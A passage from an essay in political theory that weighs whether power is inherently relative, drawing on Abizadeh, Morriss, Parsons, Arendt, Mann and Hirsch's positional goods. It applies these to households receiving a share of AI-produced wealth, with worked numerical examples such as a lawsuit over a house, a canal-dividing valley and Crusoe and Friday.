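Taking an average treats every other state as equally dangerous, which is often wrong. Lieshout cites Kenneth Boulding's rule that a state can field less strength the further from home it operates. If A borders B and the other three states are across an ocean, A may be right to worry mainly about B. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes the claim that having more states generally eases the problem. He argues that the claim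 depends on two inaccurate implicit assumptions.

### From states to citizens

Citizens have a common enforcer, which states lack. In Powell's terms, police and courts raise the cost of using force, so a household need not fear that a neighbor who has become much richer will seize its home. But the neighbor can legally outspend the household in a lawsuit or planning dispute, which costs far less than a war, so the gap in wealth can still matter there.

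Elections resemble a rivalry between two states, since one side can win only if the other loses. According to Read, the political scientist William Riker proposed treating democratic politics as purely zero-sum. Riker admitted that participants also have common advantages, but ignored them to concentrate on how to win. His simplification may suit the study of campaigns, but it does not show that citizens can gain power only at one another's expense.

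Snidal's reply applies to citizens only if power is spread among several strong parties. A worker in a town with twenty employers can leave one that mistreats her, much as a state can look for a new ally. If the town has only one employer, her situation is closer to the case of two states, and the other side is far stronger. That employer may also influence the local court, which would then protect her less.

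Weaker citizens can try to make up for this by acting together. But Lieshout holds that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for members to notice when someone fails to do their part. A dozen tenants on a rent strike in one building can see who has started paying again, but millions of people who receive payments from the same companies cannot keep track of one another as easily.

Lieshout also argues that large differences in strength make states less sensitive to gaps in what they gain. A small country next to an empire is already at the empire's mercy, so another year of imperial growth changes little. Similarly, if a household would already lose a lawsuit to an opponent who can outspend it ten to one, it may not be in much more danger if the opponent can outspend it a hundred to one, though it would be no safer either.

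The theory of relative gains is mainly about when to refuse a deal, and this is where citizens differ most from states. When A refuses to trade with B, B loses the 30 it would have gained, but a household that refuses its share of AI-produced wealth does not stop the controllers from growing richer. Each dollar the household accepts makes the gap two dollars smaller than if it had refused, because the household has one more and the controllers have one less. This is true even if the gap keeps widening for other reasons. Unless the payment gives the controllers a new hold over the household, refusing it would leave the household poorer and the controllers slightly richer.

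## Power as the ability to bring things about

A household that takes its share of new wealth can do more than before, even while the gap between it and the richest people widens. Many philosophers would say it has therefore gained power. Peter Morriss defines power as the capacity "to effect outcomes", meaning to bring about states of affairs, and Abizadeh treats this definition as the model of the view. The definition refers only to the agent. Another person's rise in power can still reduce the agent's, but only if that person gets in the way.

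The German sociologist Max Weber made opposition part of his definition of power. *Power and Integrated Health Care* quotes him as defining it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Dahl built on Weber's definition and also described power as a relation between people, in which A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. Abizadeh finds both ways of thinking about power in Hobbes's two definitions, of power as excess and as present means.

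The argument about shared wealth starts from the claim that power is comparative. That claim is close to true by definition if Weber is right that power always involves somebody's resistance, but if Morriss is right, its truth depends on the circumstances.

### Why ability comes first

Power-over looks like one kind of ability. A landlord who can get a tenant to leave can bring about the tenant's departure, so Morriss's definition covers the case. Dahl's definition does not cover a woman who can swim across a river, because she does not get anyone else to do anything.

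Dahl's definition also seems to attribute power to people who have none. In one of Abizadeh's examples, an aspiring leader orders a crowd to march and the crowd loudly refuses. She has caused people to do something they would not otherwise have done, but not what she wanted. In another, which he takes from Morriss, a man pulls out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery without exercising any power. Neither the leader nor the man wanted what happened, and for Abizadeh the core of power is the capacity to obtain what one might want. A defender of Dahl could reply that "getting" people to do something already implies wanting them to do it. This reading repairs the definition but brings it closer to Morriss's.

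Dahl's account is harder to apply to groups. Abizadeh imagines three assassins pushing a car off a cliff with their victim tied up in the trunk. Pushing the car takes at least two people, and all three push. If any one of them had stayed home, the victim would still have died, so no single assassin made the difference. But each belongs to two of the three pairs that would have been enough, and Abizadeh concludes that each partly caused the death and had some power to bring it about. Similarly, no single vote decides a landslide election, but it would be strange to say that none of the winning voters had any power.

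### Assistance and resistance

Abizadeh defines social power in terms of an agent *v*, outcomes *O*, helpers *X* and resisters *Y*, within a given social structure *c*, such as a system of property law. Either *X* or *Y* may be empty. When neighbors build a barn that nobody objects to, *Y* is empty. When a man climbs over a locked gate alone to cross someone's land, *X* is empty and the landowner is in *Y*.

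Including helpers reflects Hannah Arendt's emphasis on people acting together, which Weber's definition leaves out. Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of having power with others. People may act jointly on a shared intention, like the neighbors with the barn. They may coordinate strategically, as when each shopkeeper on a street stays open late because she expects the others to. Or their actions may simply combine, as when thousands vote for the same candidate without considering how anyone else will vote.

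Separating these places lets Abizadeh explain why so many writers equate all social power with power-over. They follow Weber in assuming that social power always means overcoming resistance, and then they confuse overcoming people's resistance with having power over them. But a novelist whose government bans her book may get it printed abroad, succeeding despite the censors without controlling anything they do. In one of Abizadeh's examples, a charismatic prophet's followers take joy in serving her every wish, so she has power over them although they offer no resistance. The two friends who lift a piano together need neither power over people nor the power to overcome their resistance.

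Power-over and power-with can also support each other. A general has power over a private partly because many other soldiers cooperate with the general, and a foreman's power over a crew can help its members build something together.

Weber's German phrase, *auch gegen Widerstreben*, means "even against resistance", so he may have meant power that would survive resistance if there were any. That is too demanding as a definition of all power, but it is close to what people want when they want to be safe.

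Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's definition makes all agential power social. Since *X* and *Y* may both be empty, even a castaway's ability to crack a coconut seems to count as social power. Kolodny keeps the helpers but replaces the resisters with "patients", the people affected when the agent brings about the outcome. The castaway affects nobody, so his power is not social. A factory owner who can close a plant does have social power, because closing it affects the workers, whether or not they could resist. Abizadeh has since said that even the power to lift a boulder is partly social where there are other people, because it depends on their not being disposed to prevent it. This helps explain why a hiker's power to lift a boulder on someone's land is partly social, but it doesn't apply to the castaway, who has nobody around to prevent him from acting.

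Kolodny's version removes resistance from the definition, and with it any comparison with opponents. It also covers people who suffer the effects of someone's power without helping or resisting. But when someone does resist, the outcome still depends on what each side can do, as when a tenant tries to stay in a flat while her landlord tries to evict her.

### Does ability always involve other people?

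Pansardi argues that power-to is just as social as power-over. In a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, she holds that they refer to "the same social facts", because in both cases someone changes another person's incentives and obtains an outcome. For example, a woman buying a used car has the power to get a car, and she also gets the dealer to hand over the keys, which he would not otherwise have done. On Pansardi's view, these are two descriptions of the same transaction.

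In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) accepts that people depend on one another, but he regards this as a fact about their lives that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. Most people need a seller to get a car, but a mechanic could get one by building it from scrap. Morriss also wants a narrower account of power-over, and the car sale suggests why. A customer who pays the asking price hardly seems to have power over the dealer. Pansardi answered that a relational reading best captures how social and political theorists use the word "power".

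Neither position makes power comparative, since the customer doesn't have to be richer than the dealer to buy a car from him.

Morriss also separates ability from what he calls "ableness". A person has an ability if she could do something in suitable conditions, and ableness if she can do it in the conditions she is actually in. A carpenter who can build a hut keeps that ability when she moves to a city where other people own all the land, but she loses the ableness. Pansardi considers the distinction redundant. In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) had already argued that it breaks down when applied to a committee member with the deciding vote. Brian Barry thought such a voter had ableness but not ability, while Dowding argues that the voter has neither. Even if the distinction is unclear in such cases, it helps to show how wealth can add to a household's abilities while a stronger rival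 takes away its ableness to use some of them.

### Keeping a house

Suppose Clara wants to keep her house for the next ten years. In Abizadeh's terms, she is *v*, and *O* is her still living there after ten years. The structure *c* includes property law and the town's land records, and *X* includes the roofer and the clerk who records her tax payments. Nobody else wants the house, so *Y* is empty. Taxes, insurance and repairs cost $7,000 a year, and Clara can spare $8,000. If everyone else in town became a hundred times richer and prices stayed the same, she would be just as able to keep the house.

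Then a developer claims that an old survey puts the house on his land. He is now in *Y*, and his wealth may matter. Suppose the lawsuit costs each side $5,000 a month and continues until one of them runs out of money. If Clara has $10,000 for lawyers and the developer has $100,000, she loses because she can last only two months and he can last twenty. If her means grow tenfold and his grow a hundredfold, she can last twenty months, but she still loses because he can last two thousand.

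But suppose the case takes three months and costs Clara $15,000, and the judge then reads the survey and rules for whoever is right. Clara is right, and although she would once have had to give up before the ruling, she can now afford to wait for it, so she keeps the house no matter how many millions the developer has.

Clara's power therefore depends on how she compares with the developer only because the developer resists her, and the rules determine how much that comparison matters. A reform that replaced the first kind of trial with the second would give Clara more power without changing what either side owns. She would also gain power if *X* grew, for example if a legal charity took her case for free or neighbors who remembered the old fence agreed to testify. The developer can try to change these things too, by hiring away her lawyer or lobbying for a different law.

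The power to achieve what others resist is inherently relative, but power in general is not. The first step of the argument about shared wealth is therefore too broad. Its defenders can limit that step to outcomes that others resist, but then the second step holds only to the extent that security and influence are such outcomes.

### Is security always contested?

Much of the danger people face comes from things like illness and fire rather than from anyone's wish to harm them. Suppose a household has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its home. Illness, fire and missed payments account for 2 percentage points, and people who want to take the home account for the other 1. If a tenfold rise in income cuts the first risk to 0.2 points, the household is safer overall unless the danger from other people rises above 2.8 points. That could happen in a town where the strong take what they want,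 but the danger from other people would have to nearly triple.

People can also be secure without having power. Abizadeh imagines a clean water system that needs no maintenance during his lifetime. He benefits from it constantly and his water is secure, but he has no power over what the system supplies, because it would still supply water if he preferred kombucha.

This test complicates the case of the tenant with a kind landlord. If the landlord lets her stay because she wants to stay, his conduct varies with her wishes. On Abizadeh's account, that seems to give her a kind of power, even though she does nothing. If he is too lazy to evict anyone, she merely benefits. In both cases she may lose her protection when he sells the building.

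Deliberate threats do involve resistance. If someone wants to evict Clara, her power to stay has to hold up against his efforts. *Y* may be empty today, but a neighbor who has no interest in her house this year may want it next year. If Clara wants to be safe whatever other people decide to do, she needs power that would hold, in Weber's phrase, even against resistance. To have it against everyone, she must be able to withstand the strongest person who might ever turn on her. If that person grows stronger, she could have too little power to be safe, even if he never thinks about her house.

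Few people demand that much. Baldwin's definition requires only a low probability of harm, and a strong neighbor with no reason to attack may be less dangerous than a weak one with a grudge. The disagreement is partly about how far people should rely on others' present intentions, which may be reasonable for a year but not for a lifetime.

Clara need not be able to withstand an attacker by herself, either. Abizadeh describes a society with a norm that people nearby shelter or protect anyone in danger, and another with laws that provide basic health care to anyone who needs it. Everyone in such a society has the power to have that need met, and one person's power does not reduce anyone else's. But if an attacker is strong enough to frighten or bribe the helpers, relative strength matters again.

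### Influence and opposition

Attempts to influence political decisions usually meet more resistance than a household's efforts to stay safe from illness or fire. Most decisions worth influencing bind people who disagree about them, and a council that spends money on one project has less for the others. Some requests, such as one for a bench at a bus stop, may have no opponents.

In *Democracy, domination and the distribution of power*, Pansardi (2016) argues that equal political rights do not give citizens an equal opportunity for influence, because their power to affect decisions also depends on power relations outside politics, which depend on differences in resources. Drawing on the theorist Mario Stoppino, she arranges power relations on a scale. At one end, two people have resources of equal value to each other, so their power is reciprocal. The other end is domination, where one person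 has everything that matters to the other, who has nothing to offer in return. Two people who exchange nothing have no power over each other.

This makes influence depend on a comparison, but Pansardi thinks it is enough to remove the severe inequalities that lead to domination, without requiring citizens to have equal wealth. On her account, money can protect people by letting them do without what a stronger party offers, as savings do for a worker who might be dismissed. It protects them less if the stronger party controls something they need and cannot buy elsewhere.

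Opposition can also shape a decision without an open contest. Abizadeh imagines the owner of a giant corporation, who will move it wherever corporate taxes are lowest. The government knows this and keeps taxes low without his asking. Citizens who want higher taxes would gain little by outspending him on advertising, because his influence comes from the damage his departure would do. If the corporation provides 3,000 of a region's 10,000 jobs, losing it would be a catastrophe. The region can risk losing it more easily if other employers raise the total to 100,000 while the corporation stays the same size. Growth elsewhere in the economy then weakens the owner's influence over the government, even though he is as rich as ever.

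In another of Abizadeh's examples, the owner of a small business cannot move because of family responsibilities. His taxes are low because hundreds of other small owners would leave if taxes rose. If small businesses came to need better-educated workers, he and the other owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. Abizadeh counts this as power because the outcome varies with what the owner wants. Dowding calls benefiting passively from social structures "systematic luck". Either way, the owner gets what he wants only while he wants the same thing as the people who can leave. If he alone wanted a tax break for people who look after relatives, the other owners' ability to leave would not help him get it.

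## Whether a society's total power can grow

If power is simply the ability to bring things about, everyone in a society could gain it at the same time. A new bridge lets people on both banks do things they could not do before. Yet many thinkers have assumed that the total amount of power is fixed, as Gilpin did for states. Read also finds this assumption in ancient Javanese culture. According to Benedict Anderson, people there believed that the quantity of power in the universe never changes. Anderson thought Europeans probably did not question the idea until the Industrial Revolution.

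Several twentieth-century American theorists came close to this view by tying power to conflict. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan, in *Power and Society* (1950), defined power by the threat of severe sanctions between people whose interests or values clash. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that real power in the United States was passing to a small and irresponsible class. William Riker told analysts of democratic politics to ignore the advantages that rivals share.

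But power that exists only in conflict can still grow on both sides. If two feuding neighbors each buy a guard dog, each can threaten the other with worse injury than before, so both have gained power in Lasswell and Kaplan's sense. Total power is fixed only under a further assumption, which researchers often introduced through the way they measured power.

### How counting winners made power zero-sum

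Under Robert Dahl's definition, A has power over B when A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do, whether or not B ends up worse off. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into an operation has power over the patient in this sense, and both may be glad of it.

To apply the definition, researchers had to know what B would otherwise have done. According to Read, nearly all assumed that B would have followed his own preferences or interests, so they looked for power where B acted against them. The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought that direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of what each side could do.

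Suppose researchers follow thirty disputed votes on a town council and credit each one to the side that won. If the merchants win eighteen, the homeowners win twelve, and neither side can score higher unless the other scores lower. The total is fixed at thirty because there were thirty votes, much as some indices of voting power must add up to one. The researchers would leave out a new waterworks that everyone on the council supported. Dahl, Polsby and other pluralists concluded from such contests that Americans held unequal power but that no single group won every important decision. This finding describes how power was divided, so it cannot show whether the total changed.

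The pluralists' critics also connected power with conflict. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that powerful people can also win by keeping an issue from coming to a vote. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added that they can shape what others want, so that nobody objects. He wrote that A exercises power over B "when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's ...". By this definition the doctor exercised no power, because the operation was good for the patient.

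In the 2005 edition, Lukes redefined power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering the agent's own interests or by affecting other people's interests for better or worse. He now called power that harms other people "domination" and treated it as a special case. Read suggests a reason for the change. People who fight oppression need power over their oppressors and, to some extent, over one another, as when a union holds its members to a strike. If power always harmed the people under it, those fighting oppression could only replace one domination with another.

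Counting winners also ignores the work of keeping the contest going. Read says Riker's approach takes the rules of democracy for granted, like the sidelines and referees at a football game, but a party that loses an election can reject the result, and some have started civil wars. Read considers making and preserving the rules, which rivals do partly together, as much an exercise of power as winning under them. Mark Haugaard, another theorist Read discusses, argues that losers accept defeat because the rules give them a chance to win later, and that this increases the total power in the system.

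Whether Haugaard is right depends on what one counts as power. Suppose two equally popular parties compete for ten terms of office. Without rules, the first winner bans its rival and governs for all ten, whereas with fair elections each party can expect to govern for five. Elections therefore redistribute the ten terms without adding to them. The total grows only if one also counts what the losers can still do out of office, such as suing the government or organizing for the next election, and what both sides save by not fighting. Read adds that the argument becomes doubtful where the same group always loses.

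### Parsons: creating power as banks create credit

The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the fullest theory of how total power can grow, which began as a reply to Mills. Scott (2017), in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis*, notes that Mills called himself a "plain Marxist" and treated the existence of a ruling class as a hypothesis to test. Parsons disputed Mills's evidence and objected that Mills saw power only as a way for one group to get what it wants by stopping others from getting what they want. Parsons argued that people compete over wealth, but somebody has to produce it before anyone can divide it, and he thought the same was true of power. He defined power as the capacity to mobilize a society's resources for goals that the public has committed to or may commit to.

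In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons compared power to money. Money frees people from barter, in which each party must have something the other wants now. Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) explains the political version, which Parsons developed partly with the political scientist Karl Deutsch. In political barter, citizens support a ruler in return for particular decisions. In the more advanced arrangement, they support the government generally, even when they dislike some of its policies, and it takes general responsibility for leading them. The government can then act on matters that nobody bargained over in advance.

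Banks expand credit in a similar way. Suppose a hundred people each deposit $100, and the bank keeps $2,000 in its vault and lends $8,000 to a mill. The depositors still count $10,000 as theirs, and the mill has $8,000 to spend, for a total of $18,000. If the mill does well, it repays the loan with interest. But the bank can pay only twenty depositors in full on any one day. If a rumor brings thirty to the door, ten leave with nothing, and the other seventy have good reason to hurry in too. The bank can then fail even if the mill is sound, because it cannot get the $8,000 back in time.

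A town of 10,000 households might have police who can force 200 of them to pay a tax. In a normal year only 100 refuse, so the town can collect from everyone. After a bad flood, the residents set up a flood board and agree to pay its taxes and obey its rules, whatever these turn out to be. The board can now hire builders and order people to clear land. The residents have created this power without taking it from any other official. Read reports that Parsons's own example was the New Deal, when the American government took on a larger role in the economy.

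Like a run on a bank, a run on the board begins when residents suspect that others will stop paying. If 3,000 households refuse at once, the police can force only 200 of them to pay, and people who paid because they expected everyone else to pay may stop too. The board can no longer finish its flood wall, and nobody else has gained the power to finish it. Parsons thought McCarthyism had this effect in the 1950s by destroying trust in government.

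In Parsons's theory, banks must be able to enforce repayment and governments must be able to enforce laws, but both depend mostly on people keeping their commitments without force. Parsons also thought power could be zero-sum under some conditions. When officials and citizens follow routine and make no new commitments, one person can gain political power only if another loses it, just as one person can gain wealth only at another's expense in an economy with no net new investment.

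The banking comparison is weakest on who benefits. A depositor earns interest and can take the money back. A resident who obeys the flood board may get a safer home, or may find that the board has protected the rich part of town by sending the water into the poor part. Either way, the town has created the same power to control floods. Coercion theorists, who think of power as something that some people use against others, want to know which case it is. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, argues that Parsons dismisses as unimportant or simply ignores most of the points on which he and these theorists disagree. Giddens thinks the real dispute is about how a society comes to share its values and how that agreement lasts. If the residents trust the board because rich families own the newspaper, their trust is itself a result of other people's power.

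Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track a country's GDP but has nothing to say about the income of its median household.

Others reject the comparison with money. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, argues that power rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognizes it as lawful. A conquering army, for example, can tax a province whose people have never trusted it. Baldwin objects that money is something a person holds, while most theorists think of power as a relation, as purchasing power is a relation with a seller. Someone with an American quarter has money but no purchasing power at a French vending machine. This objection makes it harder to speak of a society's power as a single stock that grows or shrinks. It does not imply that the total is fixed, since Baldwin also held that two parties can gain power over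 each other at the same time.

### Arendt: power as acting together

In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) defined power as the human ability "to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence depends on weapons, so a few people can use it against many. Arendt rejected Mills's claim that violence is "the ultimate kind of power", which she saw as typical of a view held by political theorists from left to right.

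Arendt points out that governments have always been far better armed than their citizens, yet revolutions sometimes succeed. She argues that weapons help a government only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons may change hands within hours, as they did in Hungary's revolution. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle had to travel to his generals in Germany and make concessions to get the army's support. Even slaveholders, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on being better organized.

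She admits that violence can destroy power. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she writes, his nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission. But violence cannot create power, and rulers who depend on it still need people to carry it out. She thought only robot soldiers could remove that need, because they might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

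Read finds Arendt's separation of power from violence implausible. Arendt gives Vietnamese guerrillas as an example of power defeating violence, although they used violence very effectively themselves. But Read goes too far in saying that power in her account is either present or absent, in which case it would make little sense to ask whether the total had grown. Arendt says that a government's power depends on how many people support it, and she calls tyranny the least powerful form of government, so she allows for degrees. If people who used to live separately start acting together, her theory implies that there is more power than before.

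But slaveholders also acted together. The power they created was real in Arendt's sense, and they used it to keep other people enslaved.

### What a better theory would have to explain

Read thinks that neither Parsons nor Arendt offers an adequate theory. In his view, an adequate one would have to account for slavery and conquest as well as cooperation, and allow for cases in which everyone loses power. It should be as useful for criticizing a government as for defending one, whereas Parsons used his to defend American society against Mills. It should also explain how people in conflict can cooperate at the same time, and how democratic competition works.

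Read concedes much to the zero-sum view. When power is very unequal, both sides are unlikely to gain it together. Some people want glory, which requires someone else's defeat. Politics always involves conflict, and violence remains possible even in peaceful countries. War is zero-sum, because whatever helps one side hurts the other. But he points out that this makes all political power zero-sum only if a group's power in peacetime is nothing more than its chance of winning a future fight.

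Read's remaining requirement, which Parsons failed to meet, is that a theory must explain how growth in total power affects the power of particular people and groups. Read does not require everyone to gain, because that would rule out almost every reform. Freeing slaves, for example, takes power from their owners. But he does not count even a huge increase as a collective gain if it puts power in very few hands and leaves everyone else with less. He leaves open where to draw the line between these extremes.

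Read also distinguishes having power from receiving benefits. Slaves whose owner feeds them well live better but gain little power, because the food comes entirely through his actions. A household living on payments it has no way to demand is in a similar position, even if the payments are generous.

### Collective and distributive power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes two kinds of power that can change independently. Collective power is what people gain by cooperating, and they can use it on nature or third parties. Distributive power is the power of some people over others. The Encyclopedia.com entry *collective and distributive power* traces the distinction to Parsons's essay on Mills. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, Domhoff (2012) argues that distributive power appeared much later in human history than collective power.

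Mann (2013), in *The Industrial Revolution and old regime liberalism in Britain, 1760–1880*, calls the Industrial Revolution the greatest surge in collective power in world history, but finds no comparable revolution in who had power over whom. In Read's summary of Mann's account, the first states, which arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere around 3000 BC, created enormous new power, but most of their people lost by it because they could no longer leave.

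An invented case shows how both kinds of power can change at once. A hundred families farm a valley, ten of them upstream and ninety downstream. Together they dig a canal, and the valley's harvest doubles. The upstream families control the gate that lets water into the canal. The downstream families plow over their old ditches to plant more grain, so they now depend on the canal.

| Sacks of grain a year | Before the canal | After the canal |
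|---|---|---|
| Whole valley | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Each upstream family | 100 | 650 |
| Each downstream family | 100 | 150 |
| A downstream family whose water the upstream families cut off | 90 | 40 |

Every family has more grain, and the valley's collective power over nature has doubled. But the upstream families can now do the others much more harm. A downstream family would once have lost 10 sacks a year if they cut off its water, and it would now lose 110. It would therefore give up almost 110 sacks a year to keep its water. If the upstream families demand that much, it will have little more than 40 left, whereas before the canal they could not have pushed it below 90.

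The families could have doubled the harvest without this result. If the downstream families had kept their ditches working, they could still harvest 90 sacks with the gate closed. If the two groups had to agree before anyone closed the gate, the upstream families could not use it as a threat. No one could tell from the total harvest which of these arrangements the valley had chosen.

The downstream families may still have a threat of their own. Suppose the canal fills with silt unless they dig it out every spring. If all ninety families refuse, each upstream family's harvest falls back to 100 sacks, a loss of 550, while each downstream family loses 110. A family that refused alone would hardly affect the canal and might lose its water. The downstream families can protect themselves if they act together, as Arendt's theory would suggest. But if the upstream families buy a dredging machine,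 they can clear the silt without help, and the downstream families lose their threat even though the valley still produces 20,000 sacks and nobody is poorer.

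## Power as a positional good

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into two parts. The "material economy" produces things such as cloth and grain, which people can make with less and less labor without lowering their quality. The "positional economy" covers things that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or that get worse as more people use them. Hirsch never defined a positional good precisely. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs his meaning as a scarce good whose supply, at least for some years, is fixed or nearly fixed unless its quality falls.

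Some of these limits are physical, such as the fixed number of Rembrandt paintings. Others are social. A status symbol no longer confers status when everyone owns one, and a beach valued for being undiscovered loses that appeal once tourists arrive. Hirsch counted leadership jobs as socially scarce. A company could appoint forty chief executives, but none of them would have the authority of a sole chief executive.

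People get such goods by ranking high in something else, usually income or qualifications. If ten people apply for three good jobs, the three best qualified get them. If all ten then study for two more years, the same three will probably still get the jobs. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, quotes Hirsch's comparison with a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Likewise, if everyone's income rises tenfold, buyers bid up the price of lakeside plots and the same families end up with them. Hirsch called this competition zero-sum. Tyssedal considers that only roughly right because supply is often not quite fixed. Builders can add a few houses to a leafy suburb, for example, before it stops being leafy.

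### Crusoe and Friday

The economist Ugo Pagano thinks Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for two different things. Pagano's *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* treats natural resorts as positional only in a weak sense, because a person can enjoy a beach alone, and people of similar wealth and tastes could share it fairly equally. Nobody can enjoy power or status alone, so Pagano reserves the term for goods like these.

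Pagano defines positional goods as the opposite of public goods. When a port builds a lighthouse, every crew gets the same light. When Robinson Crusoe eats a fish, nobody else gets any of it. But Crusoe can have power over Friday only if Friday is subject to his commands, which Pagano describes as Friday consuming a negative amount of power. Before Friday arrives, Crusoe has the whole island to himself but no power in this sense, and a better harvest would not give him any. Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, adds that Crusoe puts all his time and energy into surviving until Friday arrives, and then has to spend some of it on gaining power over him.

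Pagano expresses this with a number *t*, the amount that a second person consumes when the first consumes one unit. For a pure public good *t* is 1, for a private good it is 0, and for a pure positional good it is −1. The same good can have a different *t* for different people. A country's military security may be worth as much to one citizen as to another, so *t* is 1 among them. But it may make a rival country's citizens equally insecure, so *t* is −1 for them. That is why Pagano thinks spending on security can turn into an arms race.

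This sum of positive and negative power is always zero, but it doesn't measure whether people are better off. Suppose Crusoe gives the orders when he and Friday fish, and Friday gives them when they build boats. Each has one positive and one negative unit of power, which add up to zero, the same total as if neither ever gave orders. Yet they may catch more fish and build better boats than they would without orders. Vatiero likewise separates what people consume from how much they like it, since some people may not mind being under someone else's power.

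### What the competition costs

Pagano and Vatiero's *Positional goods and legal orderings* (2018) argues that people give up other goods to compete for positional ones, and that their efforts may cancel out, so that nobody gets ahead.

Suppose Crusoe and Friday each work ten hours a day and catch one fish an hour. Either can spend four of those hours making weapons. If only one does, he commands the other. Commanding is worth six fish a day to him, and being commanded is as bad for the other as losing six. The table gives the value of each man's day in fish, with Crusoe's first.

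| | Friday only fishes | Friday makes weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe only fishes | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| Crusoe makes weapons | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Crusoe and Friday are each better off making weapons, whatever the other does. So both make them, and each ends up with 6 fish when he could have had 10. If only Crusoe armed himself, they would catch four fewer fish between them, because he would have less time for fishing. When Friday also arms himself, they lose another four, and his weapons only cancel Crusoe's advantage.

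Pagano and Vatiero give the example of two workers who each take a more dangerous job to out-earn the other. They end up with equal pay and more injuries. The families of San Gimignano, in medieval Tuscany, built about eighty towers to display their power and wealth, though the towers were no good for living in or for defense. Vatiero says the families left gaps the width of a brick between the towers because sharing walls would have made building cheaper, and they wanted towers to stay too expensive for their poorer neighbors.

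The effect of growth on such a competition depends on whether the value of command rises with the catch. Suppose better nets let Crusoe and Friday catch ten fish an hour. If commanding the other man is still worth only six fish, neither will give up forty fish for it, and both will go back to fishing. But if the commander can take a share of the larger catch, command may now be worth sixty fish. Every number in the table is then ten times as large, and both men still make weapons. Each ends up with ten times as many fish as before but no more power over the other.

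Growth therefore need not make people compete harder for position. A Statistics Norway discussion paper, *Are there social limits to growth?*, finds no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. As people consume more, they might care more about status and less about further consumption, but the price of status can change too.

Pagano is more pessimistic about modern capitalism. He argues that in agrarian societies birth largely determined who had power, and power gave access to wealth, whereas in industrial societies wealth gives access to power. A person can enjoy only so many dinners, but someone who wants wealth for position needs more whenever a rival catches up. Pagano admits that this account may be too schematic, but if it is broadly right, the prize grows with the economy, as in the case where command is worth sixty fish.

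### When rank determines value

In 2006, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defined a positional good differently, as one whose absolute value to its possessors depends on their "place in the distribution of the good". Drissen explains the difference with two members of a political party, Ana and Ben, who both want to lead it. For Hirsch, the leadership is positional because the party can have only one leader, but Ana's degree is not, because universities can award more degrees. For Brighouse and Swift, the degree is also positional, because it helps Ana less if Ben has a better one.

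Because this definition concerns value, one person's gain need not equal another's loss. If a rich family builds a larger house to impress its neighbors, it may gain only a little prestige, while rising prices force a poorer family out of the neighborhood. Drissen therefore proposes calling such competitions "win-lose" instead of zero-sum.

Drissen also reports the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar's distinction between goods for which only the order matters and goods for which the size of the gap matters too. If the best-qualified applicant always gets the job, the runner-up loses however small the gap. In a housing market, it matters how much more other people can pay.

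Brighouse and Swift conclude from their definition that taking a positional good away from those who have most of it can benefit everyone else, even if nobody else receives it. Suppose 60 people in a town have one vote each and 40 have two. The 60 are a majority of the people but have only 60 of the 140 votes, or 43 percent. Doubling everyone's votes would not change that share, but abolishing the second votes would raise it to 60 percent, even though the 60 would receive no extra votes.

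Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, turns the point about doubling into a test. A good is positional only if increasing its supply cannot make it more valuable to people who have less of it without changing their relative position. Votes meet this condition. Freiman argues that education does not, even as a way to get work, because a better-educated society may create more jobs for its least educated members. For example, taking education away from those at the top might open five jobs to people lower down but prevent six others from being created.

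In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) distinguishes "position-defined" goods, such as first place in a race, from "position-sensitive" ones, whose link to rank depends on circumstances. A society cannot give everyone first place without making it worthless, but it can change what people gain from their rank. If money could buy only consumer goods, and not political influence or much better schools and doctors, having less money than others might matter little.

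### Positionality as a matter of degree

Pagano allows for values of *t* between −1 and 0, and thinks that such partly positional goods are more common than pure ones. Alberti, Secco and Nagar, in *Positional Non-Cooperative Equilibrium*, go further and place all goods on one continuous scale. In their model of status, someone who holds an amount *a* of a good while another person holds *b* has an effective amount of

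*s* = (*a* + *b*) × *a*ᵖ / (*a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ)

where *p* measures how positional the good is. Suppose two people hold 4 and 2. If *p* is 0, the good works like a public good and each effectively has 3. If *p* is 1, it is an ordinary private good and they have 4 and 2. If *p* is 2, they have 4.8 and 1.2. As *p* gets very large, they approach 6 and 0, which Alberti and colleagues treat as Pagano's zero-sum case. The match is not exact, since the weaker person in Pagano's account has a negative amount and this formula never goes below zero.

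The formula is about status, but it can also show how much the degree matters for power. For example, a household might have $2,000 to spend on a lawsuit against an opponent with $20,000, and later have $20,000 when the opponent has $2 million.

| Degree of positionality, *p* | Household's effective amount before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $674 | $2,018 |
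| 2 | $218 | $202 |
| 3 | $22 | $2 |

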